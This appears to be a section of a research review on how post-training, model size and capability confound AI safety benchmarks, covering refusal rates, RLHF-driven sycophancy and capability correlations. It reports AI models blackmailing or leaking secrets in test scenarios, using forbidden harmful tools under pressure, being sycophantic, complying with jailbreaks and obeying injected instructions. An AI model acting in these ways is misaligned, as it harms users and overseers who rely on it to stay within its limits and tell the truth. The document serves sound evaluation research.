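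Itzhak and colleagues' result extends to refusal in one sense, because models with the same base fail on the same requests. But Chang and colleagues used one post-training recipe for all 150 models, so their percentages don't measure the effect of changing the recipe.

Training only one model per condition can mislead, as it can in van der Wal and colleagues' repeated Pythia runs. With one model per dataset, Chang and colleagues would have ranked two datasets in the wrong order in 23% of comparisons. A gap of a few points between an 8B and a 70B model could also be partly due to chance, although models that large may vary less than 1B models.

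Post-training can greatly change how often a model refuses requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) measured refusals in versions of the same base model at different points in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. From the first version tested to the last, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100% to 96%. The recipe includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce unnecessary refusals. A test with only harmful requests would have shown just the smaller drop, making the model look slightly less safe.

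Removing some of the tuning data can be enough to change a model's safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traced losses in safety to particular training examples and filtered them out. For Qwen3 1.7B, this cut the success rate of an automatic attack from 47.7% to 37.0%, while the rate was 52.0% when examples were removed at random. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall, so a loss of capability doesn't explain the improvement.

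Pretraining can also change harmful compliance without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to pretraining. Attacks on the best of the resulting base models succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for ordinary pretraining.

Pretraining can affect how a model responds to later tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a pretraining run that differed only in the last portion of text, which was safety-related in one and ordinary web text in the other. After instruction tuning, the safety branch refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web branch 89.5%. Both were then trained with the same direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both refused less afterwards, but the safety branch's refusal rate fell far less than the web branch's.

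The post-training method and the base model also affect how refusal works inside a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three refusal-training methods to three models of 8B or 9B parameters. Training on written reasoning about safety produced a distinctive internal pattern in all three models, but how reliably they could steer refusal also depended on the model's architecture.

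Tuning on data unrelated to safety can also affect refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, then sent the models 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. In the most variable case, it ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. When they tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less, so the content of the new answers seems to matter more than tuning itself.

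Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper are for the base versions. If they used the base versions, part of the rise could come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

An apparent effect can disappear when the analysis accounts for variation between seeds. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) used five seeds per training condition. Two differences that had looked real were no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis accounted for random variation in both the seeds and the choice of prompts.

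### The same size with opposite safety profiles

Developers can isolate the effects of training much better than outsiders can. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give as much help as it safely could. OpenAI also compared two of its products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which were trained with the same two approaches but differed in many other ways. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, which makes it more plausible that the safety training caused the differences between the products.

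Outsiders have to rely on pairs of models that developers release. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B comes in two versions with the same architecture and parameter counts: Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. The benchmark has 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, all in a simulated environment.

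| | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful tasks, choosing its own tools | 74.4% | 27.2% |
| Refused harmful tasks, with the right tools supplied | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| Refused harmless tasks, choosing its own tools | 0% | 1.7% |
| Average share of harmful steps carried out | 24% | 69% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that training for complex planning may have weakened the model's earlier safety training. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two versions differ both in how Alibaba trained them and in how they answer. Reasoning at length might lead a model to accept a task it would otherwise refuse, even if its safety training were intact. Testing one set of weights with reasoning switched on and off would help separate these explanations.

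An agent that fails to plan a task can also appear to refuse it, and Ma and colleagues think this makes some models look safer on complicated tasks. That probably explains little of the gap here, because the Instruct model turned down 72% of harmful tasks before taking any action, compared with 26% for the Thinking model.

This pair shows how much a size comparison can depend on the choice of version. Qwen3-32B refused 16.0% of the harmful tasks when choosing its own tools. Its refusal rate was 11 percentage points below the Thinking version of the 235B model in the same family, and 58 points below the Instruct version.

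### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

RLHF can make a model more sycophantic without changing its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which this happens. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward the preference model gives the reply, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

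Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability *p* before training and *p′* after it. Their result implies that

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ the average over the rest, which correct the user. Sycophancy therefore rises whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

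The increase depends on how often the base model already agrees. If every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0 and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed 2% of the time would reach only 5%. A larger model might gain less sycophancy from the same training if its knowledge made it less likely to agree before training. De Marez and colleagues' results give little support for that, since their base models gave in to pressure at about the same rate at every size.

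Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to the raters' choices. With weak optimisation, what matters is the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply to the correcting one, because a strong preference counts for more than a mild one. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds are

$$\frac{9 \ln(0.60/0.40) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

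Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs, yet the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public preference models favour agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

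They then applied rejection sampling, as Ganguli and colleagues had, to an instruction-tuned model. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement got a higher reward and fell on the others. The model's weights never changed, so the reward must have caused the shift. An RLHF-trained version was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned one across all the questions.

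The opposite effects on different questions may help explain why Perez and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to sycophancy. If a preference model rewards agreement on some questions and penalises it on others, the resulting changes in sycophancy can partly cancel out. However, Perez and colleagues asked about opinions, so the balance may have been different.

### Uneven effects of post-training

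Post-training can also strengthen some effects in a model while weakening others. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They changed one attribute at a time, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved the log-odds between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on three kinds of question, before and after post-training, in seven pairs of models with 7B to 9B parameters.

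Instruction tuning made OLMo 3 more responsive to personas on average. The effect of a persona's attribute became stronger in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and kind of question, but the effect of gender became weaker in all three kinds of question.

DPO, the next stage, changed OLMo 3's persona effects more evenly than instruction tuning did. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict the effects after each stage by multiplying all the effects from just before it by the same number. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the error by about 73% for DPO but only 3% for instruction tuning.

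The pattern of changes in one model predicted the changes in another poorly. Zhou and colleagues took the pattern from one pair of models, adjusted its overall strength and used it to predict the changes in a different pair. In 40 of 42 tests, this was less accurate than multiplying every effect by one number. Models of about the same size can therefore respond quite differently to post-training.

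Post-training had a small but consistent effect on a much broader measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They tested how well Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models predicted each participant's responses, and compared each post-trained model with its base model.

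The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. The average was 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. All three are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. The base models' advantage appears across the range of sizes in their plot, but they don't give an average effect for each size.

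Greater certainty can explain at most part of why post-trained models are worse at predicting varied human responses. Post-training tends to make models more certain of their answers, which could by itself worsen these predictions, but greater certainty alone would not change how often a model's top choice matches people's choices. After post-training, the top choice matched less often.

Among Qwen instruct models, the average effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Changes in post-training are a plausible reason for the increase, but the generations also cover different sizes, because the latest generations have no base models as large as Qwen2.5-72B.

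Post-training can make models more or less human-like, depending on what the developer trains them to do. Centaur, a model tuned on data from human experiments, predicted people's behaviour better on tasks outside its training data, with an average *d* of 0.28.

### Why comparing a base model with an instruct model is hazardous

A base model and its instruct version are hard to test in the same way. Instruct models are trained to take prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for each speaker's turn. Base models may never have learned these markers. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used chat-formatted prompts with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model produced gibberish.

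Researchers often give each model a prompt format that suits it. For example, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives instruct models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. Any difference in the answers could then come from the prompt as well as from post-training.

Prompt format can affect results more than training does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' answers were from a target distribution, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.540 with its chat template but 0.317 in the format used for the base model, which scored about 0.198. About two thirds of the apparent gap between the base and instruct models came from the format.

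Using one format for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may suit one of them better. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models short stories in which a character may not know that someone has moved an object. All the models completed the same sentence about where the character thinks the object is. The 21 instruct models averaged 59.4% on this task and 62% when the researchers asked a question in the chat template instead. The best models didn't improve, so the main conclusions held, but a study looking for a difference of 2 or 3 points between base and instruct models could have reached the wrong conclusion.

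A better design tests both models in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does this and tries 14 other wordings. Binz and colleagues tested their instruct models with and without chat templates and found the templates made predictions worse. Their main results use no template, so the chat format didn't cause the post-trained models' disadvantage there.

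Even the template can differ between a model and its base version. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B comes with the same template as its base version, but Qwen3-1.7B does not. A researcher who used each model's default template would have a matched comparison at 8B and an unmatched one at 1.7B, and could mistake an effect of the template for an effect of size.

Researchers also have to choose between measuring a model's probabilities and reading the text it writes. A base model may answer a question and then go on to write several more questions. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, A and B, avoids this problem. But this method always produces a choice, even if an instruct model would almost certainly have refused to pick either, so the result may describe an answer that users would almost never see.

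With written answers, the researcher has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a test of stereotyping has 100 questions, and a base model gives the stereotyped answer to 50 of them. Its instruct version refuses 60 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 24 of the other 40. If the researcher treats refusals as missing data, the stereotyping rate rises from 50% to 24/40 = 60%. If the researcher counts them as non-stereotyped answers, the rate falls to 24%.

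Both figures are correct. The 24% is the share of all the questions that got a stereotyped answer, and the 60% is the share among the 40 questions the model answered. Those 40 may not be typical of the full set. To see how post-training changed the answers themselves, the researcher could compare the two models on only those 40 questions and report the refusal rate separately.

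## Surveys that correlate safety scores with general capability

Many safety tests partly measure capability, so a larger model can score as safer just because it is more capable. To find out how often this happens, some researchers measure the general capability of many released models and correlate it with the models' scores on each safety test. If a safety test ranks models in nearly the same order as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, a higher score on it is weak evidence that a developer has made a model safer in any way other than by making it more capable.

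### From a table of scores to one correlation

The best-known survey of this kind is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models (models tuned for conversation), from 0.5B to 180B parameters, and analysed the two groups separately. Their method has four steps:

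1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns on which the models differ most. A model's total under these weights is its capability score.
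4. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and correlate the two rankings. The result is the safety benchmark's capabilities correlation.

In symbols, if *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the benchmark's weight, then

$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

This single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve columns among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others, so one score summarises the results fairly well. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the 0.5B Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

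The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the sum of *d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

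Ren and colleagues set up every safety score so that higher means safer. A positive correlation with capability therefore means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means the opposite. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks for chat models correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as closely related to general capability as one capability benchmark is to another.

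### Which safety scores follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. The rest had weak or negative correlations. (Ren and colleagues print these figures as percentages, so 0.822 appears as 82.2%.)

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral cases correctly | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.787 | 0.642 |
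| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the text settles the question | 0.768 | 0.836 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past refusals | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question | −0.373 | 0.308 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.656 |

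ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant, which is mostly a matter of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy questions test what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the contrast, but they warn against relying on it. They mainly argue that researchers are bad at guessing which safety tests measure capability, so the designers of each new test should calculate and report its capabilities correlation.

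It is easy to misjudge what a safety benchmark measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions about people from different social groups and has two halves. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names someone may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated half, the text gives the answer, so the task is close to ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ includes the disambiguated half as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

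The sycophancy questions come from Perez and colleagues' collection, on which sycophancy rose with size in Anthropic's base models but not in OpenAI's. Across these 27 open base models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, which is consistent with the Anthropic result.

A rank correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so even a perfect rank correlation would reflect only a small difference in behaviour.

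A test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. It may be a capability test with a safety label, or greater capability may improve the safety property it measures. For example, a model that knows more medicine probably gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems that greater capability won't solve. They also ask developers not to claim safety progress unless a model's safety has improved by more than its gain in capability would predict.

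The weaker correlations are uncertain. With 26 independent models, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of at least about 0.39 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and the correlation of −0.373 for ambiguous BBQ falls just short. The real threshold is probably higher, because eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family and so aren't fully independent.

### How the scoring rule brings capability in

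The same answers can give a high or low capabilities correlation depending on how researchers score them. Calibration is the clearest example. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration is useful for safety because it helps users tell when to distrust an answer.

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, and suppose a share *a* of them are right. In the simple version that looks only at the chosen answer, their average score is

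$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = \underbrace{(a-c)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The first term on the right is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second doesn't involve confidence, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is 95% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. It is slightly overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so if the Brier score is treated as a measure of calibration, the second model gets the better score because it is more accurate, even though it is worse calibrated.

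Root mean squared calibration error avoids this by averaging only the first term and taking the square root. It gives the first model 0 and the second 0.05. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with calibration error. They found a similar contrast in image classifiers (0.985 and 0.152). On a test of physical common sense, though, calibration error correlated more strongly with accuracy among chat models, at 0.479.

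The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on a single model if neither method changes the model's accuracy. It is misleading for ranking different models, such as models of different sizes.

A similar problem affects R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scored the same answers in several ways. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Among 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

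F1 also rewards a model that doesn't discriminate at all. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe catches all of them and is right π of the time, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect score.

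### Does the correlation describe the models or the industry?

Developers have improved both capability and safety tuning over time. A newer model may therefore score higher on both, even if neither affects the other. The capabilities correlation would then reflect only that both improved over the same period, and making a model more capable without extra safety tuning would not make it safer.

The base models are a partial answer to this objection. They have had no safety tuning, so progress in tuning can't explain why their scores still correlated with capability on ETHICS (0.703), MT-Bench (0.642) and TruthfulQA (0.697), even though larger models did worse on TruthfulQA when it first appeared. Progress in tuning also doesn't easily explain the negative correlations, because better tuning of newer models should have pushed those correlations upwards.

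The objection is much stronger for behaviour that post-training shapes directly. Ren and colleagues say their findings don't change markedly between base and chat models, but some clearly do. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation with capability of −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models. More capable base models probably comply more because they understand the request better and nothing has trained them to refuse it. Post-training weakened that relationship, and different post-training could weaken it further or reverse it.

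A more direct check would be to calculate the correlations within one generation of models. The sample includes eight sizes of Qwen1.5, all from the same developer and period. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but if a correlation disappeared within this family, that would suggest that differences between developers or release dates had produced it in the full sample.

### Is the capability score just a measure of size?

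The first principal component is the combination of scores that separates the models most, and in a sample running from 0.5B to 180B parameters it might mostly reflect size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. In a standard statistical model of the scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Parameter count, on a logarithmic scale, explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Principal component analysis gave a similar result.

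In the alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, size affects several separate capabilities and these capabilities affect the scores:

$$\text{size} \rightarrow \text{capabilities} \rightarrow \text{benchmark scores}$$

Both steps allow for error, so two language models of the same size can differ in capability, and a language model can score above or below its capability on a particular task. The statistical model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, because they can't fall below chance or rise above 100%. With these changes, three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing tasks, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on tasks with many steps.

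Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the results support a weaker conclusion. If size explains about half of the factor, something else explains the rest. Removing the effect of size on each task lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well for their size on others.

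The split into three factors seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity, though. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks with less error than the principal-component method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

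None of the 19 tasks tests safety, so these results don't directly show how treating size separately would affect a safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues' published scores give a rough idea. Ranking their 26 chat models by total parameters gives nearly the same order as ranking them by capability score, with a correlation of about 0.89. Across the base models, capability correlated at 0.965 with training compute, so ETHICS scores correlated almost as strongly with compute (0.816) as with capability (0.822).

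We therefore can't tell from the survey whether a safety score follows capability or some other consequence of size. Separating the two would take many pairs of models in which the smaller one is more capable, and the sample has only a few. In one such pair, Llama 3 8B has a capability score of 1.10 and the 72B Qwen1.5 has 0.76.

### An audit on newer models

Wang and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks for agents agree with each other, and whether they measure anything beyond capability. They started with up to 22 models from nine organisations, released in 2024 or 2025. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Besides R-Judge, the main safety benchmarks were InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful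 tasks.

They used partial rank correlation to remove the effect of capability. They ranked the models on two safety scores and on capability, used the capability ranks to predict each safety ranking, then subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. A positive correlation means that models that are safer on one test than their capability predicts also tend to be safer than predicted on the other.

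For ordinary correlations there is a formula that does the same job:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlate at 0.7 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22, so most of the agreement between the scores comes from capability.

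The largest partial correlation in the audit was 0.72, between AgentHarm and resistance to three well-known jailbreaks. Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't show that either measures safety in general. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. After the same adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks was detectably related to how well a model completed ordinary tasks, but with about 19 models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

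Wang and colleagues also correlated capability itself with three outcomes. These are plain rank correlations with no adjustment, and the number of models is in brackets:

| Outcome | Original models | New models only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing multi-step retail tasks | 0.60 (20) | not tested | not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | 0.07 (19) | −0.16 (40) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | not reported | 0.34 (41) |

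The second row comes from fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak confidential information to achieve its goal. In the original sample, more capable models seemed to do this more often. An update in July 2026 added 19 models, and among those the relationship was close to zero.

These results don't show that newer models have escaped an earlier trend. The interval for the original correlation of −0.44 runs from −0.85 to 0.09, which includes zero, so there may never have been a trend. Chance could also explain the change from −0.44 to −0.16. The new models came in two batches with very different correlations (0.54 from six models and 0.01 from thirteen), and the team planned the second batch after seeing results from the first.

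The jailbreak results are relevant to the objection about industry history. More capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak among Ren and colleagues' chat models, which were mostly from 2023 and early 2024, but somewhat harder to jailbreak in the newer and larger sample. The two studies used different jailbreaks and different kinds of model, so the reversal could have several causes. Still, a capabilities correlation evidently depends on the models sampled as well as the benchmark, so a figure from 2024 may not apply to the models of 2026.

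### How small samples mislead

One apparent trend in the audit disappeared when more models were included. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is roughly what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

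R-Judge specificity is a safety score whose correlation with MMLU also shrank as more models were added, from 0.85 in the first nine to 0.16 in 20. Someone who had stopped at nine would have reported that the score almost entirely measured capability.

The same caution applies to correlations within one organisation. Wang and colleagues included at least four models from each of six organisations. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.71 for Anthropic, 0.59 for OpenAI, −0.40 for Meta, −0.60 for Google, −0.90 for Qwen and −1.00 for Mistral. The average, weighted by the number of models, was −0.14, compared with 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks.

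These averages are fairly close to zero because they combine large figures with opposite signs, so they don't show that capability has no effect within an organisation. The individual figures are also weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect reversal like Mistral's would happen by chance one time in 24.

The differences between organisations were clearer. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each model's safety rank that capability predicted, then measured how much of the remaining variation lay between organisations. Their measure, ε², runs from about 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Across 33 models from seven organisations, it was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Dropping any one organisation left the first figure between 0.27 and 0.39 and the second between 0.41 and 0.69.

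Three models with similar capability scores on MMLU and GPQA differed widely in how often they avoided blackmail and leaks. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%. Their scores on the two knowledge tests don't explain these gaps. The organisations that developed them aren't necessarily the cause either, since the models may also differ in size, age and abilities that the tests miss.

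### Giving every model the same dangerous tools

Researchers can try to design a test in which capability makes little difference, instead of adjusting for it afterwards. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models simulated tools for dangerous actions in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-copying, so a model didn't need to know how to break into a system, for example, if it had a tool for doing so.

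Each of the 979 scenarios gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the model did not cause it. The model then receives up to twelve messages that increase the pressure, for example by moving a deadline closer or threatening to replace the model. The model's propensity score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

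The average score was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%. Most models rarely used the harmful tool before the pressure began. OpenAI's o3 did so about 2% of the time, but the small Qwen3 8B did so in about 58% of scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its propensity to misuse the tools.

That conclusion fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both highly capable models at opposite ends of the range. But the design doesn't completely remove the effect of capability. A model has to collect information with other tools before it can call the safe tool, but it can call the harmful tool without any. A weak model might therefore choose the harmful tool partly because it is easier to use. Sehwag and colleagues report a separate score for tool competence, which helps to identify such cases.

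Models may also differ in how well they recognise danger. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's propensity score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the description of its function and the warning about it stayed the same. Models seem to have relied on the name when deciding what to do. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the rise, since they classified the harmful tool as unsafe more than 99% of the time when asked.

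The scores also depend on the rule that the safe tool never works. A model can finish the task only by doing something forbidden, and it scores as safe if it gives up or keeps trying the safe tool. The scores therefore measure how models behave under persistent pressure with no acceptable way to succeed, and they may not predict how often models cause harm in ordinary use.

### Safer advice from better models?

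*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a correlation can depend on the range of models. The study asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people whose circumstances limit what they can do. In one case, a foreign student in the United States can't travel to a parent's burial because of a travel ban. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the person could follow the advice and how safe that would be.

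Iranmanesh and colleagues call the first of these ratings "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's theory of what people are really able to do. It rates the advice, not the model's general ability, so "feasibility" is a clearer name here. They report that safety does not consistently rise with feasibility. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, feasibility rose by 0.71 points while safety fell by 0.09. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice was much more feasible than Kimi K2.6's (4.17 against 3.11) but hardly any safer (3.08 against 3.06).

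Across all 15 models, however, the published averages for feasibility and safety are strongly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. The four models with the least feasible advice also gave the least safe advice. Among the eight models with the most feasible advice, the correlation is only about 0.17.

Eight models are too few to show that it really flattens there. The strong overall correlation is also open to doubt, because the same judge gave both ratings and may have scored generally impressive replies higher on both. In any survey, though, a sample that includes very weak models, as Ren and colleagues' did with its 0.5B Qwen, will tend to show a closer link between safety and capability than a sample of leading models would.

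### What adjusting for a knowledge test cannot remove

MMLU and GPQA measure whether a model can answer questions. They don't test planning, using tools, keeping track of a long task or producing output in the right format. Two models with the same score can differ in all of these, and a safety score adjusted for MMLU or GPQA will still reflect those differences. Wang and colleagues piloted a tool-use test but found that it mainly rewarded strict syntax.

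InjecAgent shows how such abilities affect a safety score. Wang and colleagues counted only replies in a valid format. The share of valid replies ranged from 39% to 100% and tended to be higher for more capable models. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid replies to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those replies. Counting every invalid reply as a successful attack would lower its score to 12.3%, while counting them all as safe would raise it to 73.7%. We can't determine which figure is right by adjusting for MMLU. AgentHarm has a related problem because its scoring treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

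Adjusting for capability also leaves in differences between developers' practices at the same level of capability, such as how much safety tuning they give a model. Researchers often want to study these differences, but because of them, a safety score adjusted for knowledge test results isn't a pure measure of propensity. If the question is how size affects safety overall, adjustment can remove too much, because capability is then a mediator of that effect.

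Even if knowledge were the only ability involved, an imperfect test of it would leave some of its effect behind. Suppose two safety scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with true capability and no other connection. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and adjusting for true capability would reduce it to zero. Researchers have only a test, which might have a correlation of 0.8 with true capability. Each safety score would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the test, and the partial correlation would be

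$$\frac{0.49 - 0.56^2}{1 - 0.56^2} \approx 0.26$$

A researcher could easily take that 0.26 as evidence that the two tests share a safety property beyond capability, but in this example they share only capability.

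## Tests that separate unwillingness from inability

Researchers can record in each case whether the model managed to act at all, instead of adjusting for capability afterwards. That way, they don't count a model as safe when it avoids harm only because it can't use the controls.

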